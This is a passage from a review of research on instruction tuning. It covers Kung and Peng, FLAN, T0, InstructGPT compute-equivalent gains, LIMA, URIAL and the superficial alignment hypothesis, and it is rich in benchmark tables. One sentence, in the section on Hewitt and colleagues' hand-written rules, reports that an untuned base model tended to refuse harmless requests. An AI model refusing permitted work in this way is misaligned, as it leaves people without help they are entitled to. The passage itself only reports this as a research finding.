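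In a second experiment, the definitions were intact, but the worked example in each tuning prompt had a wrong answer of the right type. With up to 50 training items per task, the wrong answers made almost no difference. With 200, the models tuned on correct examples scored slightly higher. Wrong examples in the test prompts lowered scores, so the tuned models were using the examples at test time.

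Kung and Peng also calculated what a program would score on the classification tasks by picking at random from the permitted answers.

| | Classification answers that match exactly |
|---|---|
| T5, untuned | 12.8% |
| Random choice among permitted answers | 42.6% |
| T5, tuned on one item per task | 43% |
| T5, tuned on 200 items per task | 52% |

Tuning on a single item per task raised the share of answers in a permitted format from 27 to 97 percent and raised the score by 30 points, to the level expected from guessing. Even with 200 items per task, guessing would have achieved about three quarters of the total gain. The tuned model may not have been guessing, but the first 30 points are no evidence of any ability beyond answering in the right form.

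This criticism applies to tests in which the model writes its answer and the answer must match exactly. It applies much less to T0's main results, because rank classification considers only permitted answers. On those tests, T0's base model was already close to the level of guessing, and tuning raised its average well above that. When Kung and Peng tested T0 on their own classification tasks, it scored 34.0 percent, below guessing, because more than a third of its answers were not in a permitted format. When they restricted it to the permitted answers, without changing its parameters, it scored 51.3 percent, almost nine points above guessing.

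### Whether FLAN's instructions mattered

FLAN's ablation seems to contradict Kung and Peng because the two experiments removed different things. Wei and colleagues removed the instructions and tuned on bare inputs and outputs. The model then had no indication of what kind of answer to give, and its score fell by 8 to 18 points. Kung and Peng left the permitted answers in place for classification tasks. They argue that task definitions help, as FLAN's results suggest, but only by conveying which outputs are possible.

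Their prompts also included two worked examples, from which a model can often infer what to do. FLAN had no examples, so it depended more on the instruction. But this can't be the full explanation. Kung and Peng repeated the test with T0's data, whose prompts normally have no worked examples, and a 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 60.7 when tuned and tested with stripped prompts, compared with 61.9 with the originals. For classification, at least, a list of permitted answers seems to work almost as well as the full prompt.

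Such lists sometimes carry meaning, however. In one of Kung and Peng's tasks, the model must identify what a number in a sentence refers to, and the stripped version still lists "YEAR", "AGE", "CURRENCY" and "TIME". A model could infer much of the task from those labels.

Both findings can therefore be right. An instruction matters when it gives a model information that it can't get from the rest of the prompt, and most of Kung and Peng's prompts had other sources for that information. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, on their tasks without further tuning. Removing the definitions lowered its classification score only from 45.1 to 41.7, but its score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so it clearly used the definitions when it had to write. LLaMA tuned directly on the Super-Natural Instructions tasks lost only about three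 points on either kind of task.

Model size may also matter. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters, while FLAN has 137 billion, and tuning helped only the larger models on held-out tasks in FLAN's experiments. Kung and Peng also note that models may already have some understanding of instructions after pretraining, which their experiments did not examine. A model with such understanding would have little to learn from the wording during tuning.

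### Smaller in parameters, or in compute

Even after equal preparation, comparing models by parameter count can be unfair, because how much a model learns in pretraining also depends on how much text it processes. Pretraining compute accounts for both, so it is often a better measure of size. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matches its Llama 2 with 70 billion. Llama 3 processed 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 processed 2 trillion, so their pretraining compute was similar, at about $7\times10^{23}$ operations for Llama 3 and $8\times10^{23}$ for Llama 2.

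The next table uses published training totals for the three projects' base models. The GPT-3 figures appear in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

| Tuned model | Parameters | Pretraining compute (operations) | GPT-3's parameters compared with the model's | GPT-3's compute compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 137 billion | 3.55 or $5.54\times10^{23}$ | 1.3 times | 0.9 or 0.6 times |
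| T0 | 11 billion | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | 16 times | 9.5 times |
| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | $2.38\times10^{21}$ | 135 times | 132 times |
| GPT-3, untuned | 175 billion | $3.14\times10^{23}$ | | |

FLAN has fewer parameters than GPT-3, but its pretraining took more compute. There are two published totals for the pretraining compute of its base model, LaMDA-PT. *LaMDA* (2022) gives the lower one, which Google's researchers calculated from 1,024 chips running for 57.7 days at 56.5 percent of their maximum speed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives the higher one, along with a count of 674 billion training tokens. Both totals exceed GPT-3's, so FLAN's wins don't show that a model can beat one with more pretraining. The difference in pretraining is smaller than the fivefold one that the size of LaMDA-PT's corpus might suggest, because a model need not process its whole corpus.

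T0 is still much smaller than GPT-3, but the ratio falls from 16 to about 10 because T5 processed over three times as many tokens as GPT-3. T5's design partly offsets this, since each token passes through only the encoder or the decoder, about half of the parameters. The T5 total excludes the extra 100 billion tokens of ordinary text prediction that preceded T0's tuning, but these are too few to change the ratio much.

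For InstructGPT the two ratios are nearly the same, because OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. But the small InstructGPT also learned from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. If pretraining that model took as much compute as the GPT-3 model of similar size, about $1.2\times10^{22}$ operations, including it in the small model's total reduces GPT-3's compute advantage from 132 times to 22 times. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know how much compute it took to produce the small model from scratch, though a developer who already has the reward model can reuse it without further pretraining.

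### Converting a gain into compute

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements measured on different benchmarks, so they converted each one into the pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. Take a model pretrained with compute $C$ and improve it, for example by instruction tuning. Then estimate $C'$, the compute that an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

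$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

If tuning improves a model as much as five times the pretraining compute would have, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Researchers seldom have an untuned model whose score exactly matches the tuned model's, but if a small tuned model beats a larger untuned one, the ratio of the larger model's pretraining compute to the smaller's is a lower bound on the gain.

For InstructGPT, $C$ is $2.38\times10^{21}$ operations. Raters preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the untuned GPT-3 that took $3.14\times10^{23}$ operations. An untuned model would therefore need more than 132 times the small model's compute to please raters as much. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 3,900 is the product of two estimates. They estimated that the supervised stage improved ratings more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and that reinforcement learning then improved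 them more than a further 130-fold increase would have. An untuned model with 3,900 times the small model's compute would have used about 30 times as much as the largest GPT-3, so nobody could check the figure against a real model. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined improvements usually give less than the product of their separate gains.

Neither 132 nor 3,900 measures how much compute tuning can replace in general. Davidson and colleagues call the preference figure overly optimistic as a measure of improvement because reinforcement learning trained InstructGPT to produce what raters prefer. Raters' opinion of untuned GPT-3 also depended very little on its size. Davidson and colleagues estimate that adding a prompt improved that opinion more than making the model 130 times larger did. When extra compute improves ratings so little, matching even a modest improvement takes an enormous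 amount of compute.

InstructGPT's benchmark scores show how much the result depends on the test. Suppose that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, an assumption Davidson and colleagues also use. If 132 times the compute raises an untuned model's score by $d$ points and tuning raises it by $g$ points, then

$$\text{CEG}=132^{\,g/d}.$$

The table applies this to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. For TruthfulQA, the score is the percentage of answers judged both true and informative.

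| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | Implied CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 19 | 29 | 25 | about 3,400 |
| SST, zero-shot | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 33 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 1.1 |
| SST, few-shot | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 | 0.8 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 0.2 |

On TruthfulQA, tuning helped as much as using thousands of times the compute, but the same tuning made the model worse on DROP, as shown by a value below 1. The TruthfulQA figure is so high because GPT-3 gained only six points from 132 times the compute. On SST, tuning helped as much as a 33-fold increase in compute when the prompt had no examples, but did not help when it had some.

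These are rough calculations from two untuned models each, and the straight-line assumption can fail badly. Davidson and colleagues' estimate for a different technique on a math benchmark was 1.2 million, which they considered implausibly high. They also note that the measure works properly only if each model's training compute is divided well between model size and amount of text. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so a better-trained model with the same compute would probably have scored higher and made tuning look less valuable.

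Worked examples in a prompt can produce a large compute-equivalent gain without tuning. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that includes RTE, CB and BoolQ, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with one worked example in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version with none. Davidson and colleagues calculate a gain of more than 26 from the examples alone.

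## LIMA and URIAL: a thousand examples, or a fixed prompt

If one worked example in the prompt can make a small GPT-3 outscore the largest, instruction tuning may do little more than a good prompt could. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a general claim of this kind, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, their term for instruction tuning and RLHF, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write like a helpful assistant, as well as produce forum posts, exam papers and much else, and tuning teaches it to respond as the assistant.

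The hypothesis is loosely worded. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which restates it in bits, points out that it doesn't precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters have therefore argued from quite different kinds of evidence, and critics have exploited the vagueness.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if tuning mostly teaches a format, a small set of examples should be enough. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers and used no reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. The researchers wrote the other 200. They wanted varied prompts, all answered in the same style, that of a helpful assistant.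 The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, not much more than InstructGPT's demonstrations.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with answers collected from other models in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 43 percent of prompts, Anthropic's Claude on 46 percent, Google's Bard on 58 percent and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65 percent. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than their number.

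LIMA had 65 billion parameters, more than Claude's 52 billion, so it is only indirectly relevant to small models. If a base model needs so little tuning to compete with commercial assistants, the tuning that helps a small model outperform a much larger untuned one may not teach it much either.

### What a small dataset can show

The content of LIMA's answers must have come mostly from pretraining, because a thousand examples can't contain the facts and skills needed to answer 300 varied prompts. LIMA wrote a stand-up routine about a power company in the style of George Carlin, although its tuning data included no similar task. The researchers rated 45 percent of its answers to 20 prompts unlike anything in the data as excellent and 20 percent as failures, compared with 50 percent and 12 percent in their main sample of 50.

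The researchers also tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on varying numbers of Stack Exchange examples. Using up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness, but filtering them for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

However, a small dataset could be enough even if the hypothesis were wrong, because pretraining might leave a model without a skill but able to learn it quickly, much as a violinist can learn the viola. One of Zhou and colleagues' results fits both explanations. LIMA was first tuned without any conversations, and it failed at 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 conversations to the tuning data, it failed at 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. They concluded that the model had learned to converse in pretraining. It could already converse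 to some extent before the conversations were added, but the improvement would look the same if those 30 examples had taught it to keep track of earlier turns.

The plateau also depends on the judge. Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd workers often missed errors in answers that copied ChatGPT's style. If ChatGPT's ratings also mostly reflect style, the plateau shows that a model learns a style from little data, but not whether its skills would have kept improving with more.

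### Where tuned and untuned models choose different words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models one token at a time. The tuned model first writes an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position in that answer, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer so far, and check how highly it ranks the token that the tuned model chose. A position is unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

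They did this for 1,000 prompts with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-2-chat, Meta's tuned version. They found that 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent marginal and 7.8 percent shifted. Two other pairs of models also had few shifted positions. Most shifted tokens had to do with style or caution, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Here", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In one answer about dogs, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length all fell at unshifted positions. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and converged as it went on.

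This is good evidence that the base model had the facts. But the test helps the base model a lot by having it continue the tuned model's text at every position. After "Thank you for asking! The", for example, the base model is already in the middle of a helpful answer.

A low count of shifted tokens doesn't mean the changes are simple, either. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, yet it could be very hard to work out which moves to change and how. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, report a case where one token determined whether the answer was right. A word problem required adding $204, $160 and $330. Llama-2-chat correctly wrote $694, but the base model's top choice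 for the first digit of that total was 8.

### One prompt for every question

If tuning mainly changes the opening and style of an answer, a prompt should be able to do the same. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL and placed it, unchanged, before every question. It describes how a helpful and honest assistant behaves, then gives three questions with sample answers. The first question is about renewable energy, and the second is a request for advice on interrogating a suspect. The third is about how to torture a friend who stole money, and the sample answer is a sympathetic refusal with suggestions for better options.

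GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety. The table shows the average of these six scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The "bare template" marks where the question ends and the answer begins but contains no examples.

| Base model | Untuned, bare template | Untuned, URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
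|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The untuned models with the URIAL prompt beat the tuned versions in two of three cases. In the third, most of the tuned model's lead was in safety, and the untuned model scored slightly higher on helpfulness, 4.22 to 4.10. Replacing the prompt's three examples hardly changed Mistral's score.

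The table also shows a small model beating a larger one without any tuning. With the URIAL prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored a full point higher than the 70-billion-parameter version with the bare template. When both had the URIAL prompt, the larger model scored higher.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) goes further by choosing better examples and adding hints about what the tuned model's answer contains. With this help, base models wrote answers that resembled the tuned model's answers as closely as those resembled one another. The paper treats this as evidence that tuning captures useful behavior of the base model without extending it. The hints weaken that conclusion, because they supply some of the content that the base model was supposed to produce by itself.

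### Answers without their questions

URIAL and LIMA both pair questions with answers, so a model could learn from them how the two relate. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on LIMA's answers alone, each following an empty prompt, and compared it with a copy tuned on the complete pairs. A language model judged their responses to a standard set of instructions, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the two were equally good. Against the copy tuned on complete pairs, the model tuned on answers alone won 43.3 percent of the time, and the base model won 2.4 percent.

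Recent base models may have seen instruction data in pretraining, which would make this result less surprising. The researchers therefore repeated the test on OLMo, an open model whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and the win rate was 43.7 percent. Some of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, which could reveal the pairing, but rewriting those answers left OLMo's win rate at about 43 percent.

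The researchers' explanation is that a base model already matches answers to questions but gives every answer a low probability. They checked whether

$$p(\text{its own answer}\mid\text{question})>p(\text{another question's answer}\mid\text{question}).$$

This held 80.4 percent of the time for untuned Llama 2 and 77.4 percent for the instruction-tuned copy, so tuning did not improve the matching.

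An invented example shows why that is enough. Suppose a base model, given a question, assigns a probability of 0.002 to the right answer, 0.00001 to the answer to a different question, and the rest to text that isn't an answer. Tuning on answers alone, without questions, makes every answer-like text, say, 5,000 times more probable relative to the rest. The right answer's probability rises to about 90 percent while the wrong answer's stays below half a percent, so the model now responds to the question.

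An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on four base models and had three students rate answers to 805 instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers the students found unacceptable from the models tuned on LIMA.

| Base model | Untuned | Tuned on answers alone | Tuned on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
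| Gemma 2, 2B | 99 | 17 | 14 |
| Mistral, 7B | 96 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 94 | 13 | 7 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 94 | 8 | 5 |

An and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 on benchmarks before and after tuning it on Alpaca's data. Its score fell from 63.4 to 59.8 percent on MMLU and from 55.7 to 51.0 percent on GSM8K, even though the untuned model had failed 94 percent of ordinary requests and the tuned version almost never failed them.

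In another experiment, An and colleagues mixed refusals into the answers, again leaving out the requests. The models then refused harmful requests almost as often as models trained on harmful requests paired with refusals. This was possible partly because each refusal explained the safety rule behind it and so described the kind of request being refused.

Including questions in the tuning data does help somewhat. On instructions with several requirements, Llama 3.1 met 77 percent of the requirements after tuning on question-answer pairs and 69 percent after tuning on answers alone. One instruction called for keywords after each question, separated by semicolons. The model tuned on answers alone put them before the question and used commas.

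The same is true of prompts. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. On the first part, Llama 3.1 scored 6.95 with URIAL's three examples and 6.83 with only their answers. With three more examples, chosen for their effect on the score, it scored 7.81 with the questions and 6.98 without them. Questions therefore seem to matter more when the examples are good enough to teach something beyond style.

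### Poems, chess games and three hand-written rules

Response tuning still shows a model what good answers look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether this was necessary by tuning models on one narrow task at a time. The table shows how often these models beat a copy tuned on LIMA.

| Tuning data | Llama 2, 7B | OLMo, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
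| Math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned only on poems will explain in prose how the US states got their names. The model tuned on math problems also answers general questions normally, except that it tends to finish with four hash marks and a number, as the math solutions did. The model tuned on chess is the exception, replying to almost everything with a chess game.

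Finally, the researchers did without training. They wrote a small program that gives each possible next token $w$ a score $r(w,x)$, given the text so far $x$, and combined it with untuned Llama 2:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;e^{r(w,x)}.$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The program has three rules. The first raises the score for ending the answer by 0.06 with every token written. After 100 tokens it has added 6, which makes stopping about 400 times more likely relative to other tokens. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because the base model tended to use such words to refuse harmless requests. Symbols for lists and headings get +1. The third subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already in the answer, to discourage repetition.

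With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4 percent of comparisons, about as many as after tuning on math problems. Removing any one rule cut the figure to between 10 and 16 percent. None of the rules depends on the question, so whatever connects the answer to the question must come from the base model. This is perhaps the cleanest evidence that base models have a latent ability to follow instructions, though only to a fairly low standard. Hewitt and colleagues thought only one of the paper's three sample answers was really good.

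### Skills that keep improving with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's tests mostly measured chat, where a change of style goes a long way. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on math, code, complex instructions and questions that require combining two facts, and they scored correct answers instead of preferences. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of tuning examples $D$ roughly as

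$$P\propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as much data would raise a score of 30 percent to about 48. Accuracy was still rising at several thousand examples, where LIMA's ratings had long since leveled off.

They also compared two ways to use 1,000 examples with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table shows each version's accuracy and how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to the same questions.

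| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | LIMA version preferred | Task version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA (two-fact questions) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o judge math answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This is a serious problem for LIMA, because its case rests on preferences.

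Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept decreasing as more examples were added, up to the full training set. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification and that models can improve their reasoning after pretraining, "or learn to apply it effectively".

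That last phrase is a large concession, because elicitation means learning to apply an ability. An and colleagues' results suggest that elicitation may be the better description for math. Untuned Llama 3.1, a later model of the same size, scored 55.7 percent on GSM8K with eight worked solutions in its prompt, which is higher than Llama 3 scored after tuning on 1,000 solutions. The low score after LIMA tuning therefore probably understates what the base model could do. A power law also has diminishing returns, so the first few hundred examples account for much of the gain.

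Tuning can teach facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining and wrote two questions about each. For one event, the questions were which artist had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023 and who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a version already tuned on two-fact questions that contained no recent news.

| | Direct question, base | Direct question, tuned | Two-step question, base | Two-step question, tuned |
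|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news supplied | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| After further tuning on the news | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| With the news in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

Tuning on the news raised the base model from 8 correct answers to 65, and those facts can't have come from pretraining. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that it includes the words "almost entirely" and is about ordinary instruction data, which isn't meant to convey news. The top row is better evidence for the hypothesis, because practice on unrelated questions raised the score on direct questions from 8 to 32 without supplying any of the answers. The model must already have been able to recall or guess more answers than it had given.

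### Retraining only the last layer

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A language model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, and a final layer, the matrix $W$, turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token. They froze everything in the base model except $W$ and trained $W$ to imitate the tuned model's probabilities. This lets the model favor different words but doesn't change how it processes the text, so they count any improvement as superficial.

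The new final layer was enough to match Llama-2-chat on safety and toxicity tests, but it recovered only part of the gain on math and TruthfulQA. The table gives percentages.

| | Math, 7B | TruthfulQA, 7B | Math, 13B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.7 | 34 | 6.6 | 23 |
| Untuned, URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 41 | 17.7 | 50 |
| Tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 42 | 11.4 | 51 |
| New final layer only | 14.0 | 66 | 22.6 | 55 |
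| Llama-2-chat | 23.0 | 68 | 32.4 | 71 |

Chen and colleagues report that the final layer accounts for 58 percent of the improvement in math and 78 percent of the improvement in truthfulness. They attribute the rest to deeper changes in reasoning and the use of context. The 7-billion-parameter model also shows the weakness of general ratings. Lin and colleagues' judge rated it slightly more helpful with the URIAL prompt than Llama-2-chat, but here it solves about a fifth as many math problems.

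The experiment shows that style alone can't explain Llama-2-chat's math score, but it doesn't settle whether tuning taught the model a new skill. Changes to the deeper layers could add a skill or make the model use one it already had, and freezing those layers would block both.

### Prompted models that still trail tuned ones

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on three base models, mostly using their own collection of prompts. Zhao and colleagues tested it on nine, including the untuned version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave them access to. The table shows some of the MT-Bench scores.

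| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral, 7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Averaged over both turns, the tuned version won in all nine cases. On the first turn, URIAL was ahead only for Llama 2 70B and the older Mistral, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat untuned GPT-4 prompted with URIAL. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, but it is almost certainly far larger. The prompt helped GPT-4 with the format, whereas GPT-3 had no such help in earlier zero-shot comparisons.

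However, URIAL's three examples help much less than the extensive tuning that Meta gave Llama 3. The examples are all single exchanges, and extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1's second-turn MT-Bench score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three examples closed about two thirds of its first-turn gap with the tuned version, but the researchers had picked those examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself.

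The settings for choosing tokens also made a surprising difference. With no examples, a newer version of untuned Mistral scored 6.61 on the first turn when the software always took the most probable token and penalized repetition, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Hewitt and colleagues' rule against repeated words had a similar effect.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning on the same examples. With Llama 3.1, tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best first-turn score from a prompt with 20 to 30. This favors the latent reading, since a model that does this well from 30 examples has little left to learn from thousands. But tuning on single exchanges also made the model better at conversations. Its second-turn scores were consistently higher than those from any prompt the researchers tried, and longer prompts made the model worse on that turn.

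### Large gains and latent abilities

Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, rejects the hypothesis in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025). He argues that the gains from post-training (all the training after the main pretraining run) are too large and too varied to be a matter of style. His team raised the average evaluation score of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of pretraining unchanged. Base models trained on math problems with reinforcement learning also start to write out long chains of reasoning, and then do better on many other reasoning tests.

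Lambert still thinks that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behavior already in the base model, rather than teaching these abilities. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team may gain more speed by refining a car during the season than by building a new one. On this view, Zhou and colleagues were right that abilities come from the base model, but they were wrong to think that a thousand examples could bring most of them out.

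The OLMoE figures can't confirm this, since a 13-point gain could come from elicitation or teaching. Lambert also counts the last, higher-quality stretch of pretraining text as post-training, and that text may well contain new knowledge. His better argument is about efficiency. Developers once tuned models on as many as 14 million worked math problems, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gives much higher scores. The model writes its own solutions during this training, so it is hard to see where the methods could have come from other than pretraining. The same argument could be made about the 1,000 reasoning examples used to tune s1, although those solutions came from outside the model. Lambert accepts that tuning can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, but he considers it safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining.

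## The same models before and after tuning

If Lambert is right that post-training mostly extracts abilities from the base model, a tuned model should succeed at the same tasks its base model can do when given worked examples. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models, all versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) or Mistral (7 billion).

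They were extending an argument from *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024). Lu and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments on abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models. They concluded that these abilities come from a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues suggested that tuning lets a model apply the same mechanism to an instruction alone, which would explain why tuned models succeed without examples.

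If a large model can pick up a task from examples and a small one can't, the large model has gained an ability that their argument doesn't explain, whatever that ability is called. Comparing tuned and untuned models also requires both to come from the same pretraining, a control that the 2025 experiments added.

### Two examples or 20,000

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested each base model in five settings:

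- The base model gets only an instruction.
- The base model gets two worked examples from the dataset's training set.
- A version tuned on 20,000 items from 37 of FLAN's datasets gets only an instruction.
- A second tuned version, which has learned to write two examples of its own before answering, gets only an instruction.
- The base model gets the examples that this second version wrote.

The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged over three tuning runs. For most tasks, software matched the model's free-text answer to the permitted option closest in meaning. The tuning data included the first three datasets but not the others.

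| Dataset | Chance | Base, instruction only | Base, two examples | FLAN-tuned | Example-writing version | Base, with those examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 35.9 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 | 79.5 | 37.7 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 65.1 |
| StoryCloze | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 63.2 |
| Social IQa (everyday situations) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 54.1 |
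| GSM8K, four options | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| Tracking seven objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Causal judgment | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.5 |

Across all 21 datasets, the published scores of the larger Llama 2 after FLAN tuning have a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of its base model given two examples. The correlation is 0.70 for the smaller Llama 2 and 0.55 for Mistral. When the larger Llama 2's base model is given only an instruction, the correlation drops to 0.46.

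Mistral's lower figure is probably due partly to scoring. After tuning, it tended to add irrelevant text and sometimes listed every option with a check mark or a cross. It scored 1.9 on GSM8K after tuning, compared with 62.3 for its base model with two examples.

The results on unfamiliar tasks fit the latent reading well. These six tasks were the last five in the table and one about interpreting short stories. On all six, the base model with two examples slightly outscored the model tuned on 20,000 items, though both did about as well as guessing on object tracking and causal judgment.

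Both models also failed when the researchers translated the Social IQa prompts into Scottish Gaelic. The tuned model scored 33.6 and the base model with examples scored 34.4, while guessing would score 33. Tuning on English instructions evidently did not make up for the base model's weakness in Gaelic.

### What the correlation can't show

Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do, and that tuning extends the base model's abilities only in directions set by the tuning data. A correlation between scores before and after tuning is weak support for this, because it would be a perfect 1 even if tuning had added 20 points to every score.

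Some tasks are also harder than others for any model. In the same tables, the tuned Llama's scores have a rank correlation of 0.65 with those of untuned Mistral, a different developer's model, when Mistral gets two examples. The correlation with Llama's own base model is almost the same, at 0.68. Differences in chance level between tasks could inflate both numbers, but on the 15 tasks with a known chance level, subtracting it gives correlations of 0.67 with Llama's own base model and 0.74 with untuned Mistral. So most of the agreement reflects the difficulty of the tasks, or a limit common to models of this size and period, rather than anything a tuned model inherited from its own pretraining.

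The tuning data mattered most clearly for entailment. Given two examples, the base model scored barely above chance on SNLI, while the tuned model scored 80.7. SNLI was in the tuning data, so tuning could easily have taught the model the task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore varied the tuning data and tested on MNLI and QNLI. They group QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, with the entailment tasks.

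| Llama 2, 13B | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, two examples | 51.5 | 41.5 |
| Tuned on writing tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| Tuned on writing and language understanding, without entailment | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| The same, plus QNLI | 74.4 | 56.5 |
| The same, plus MNLI instead | 68.0 | 64.8 |

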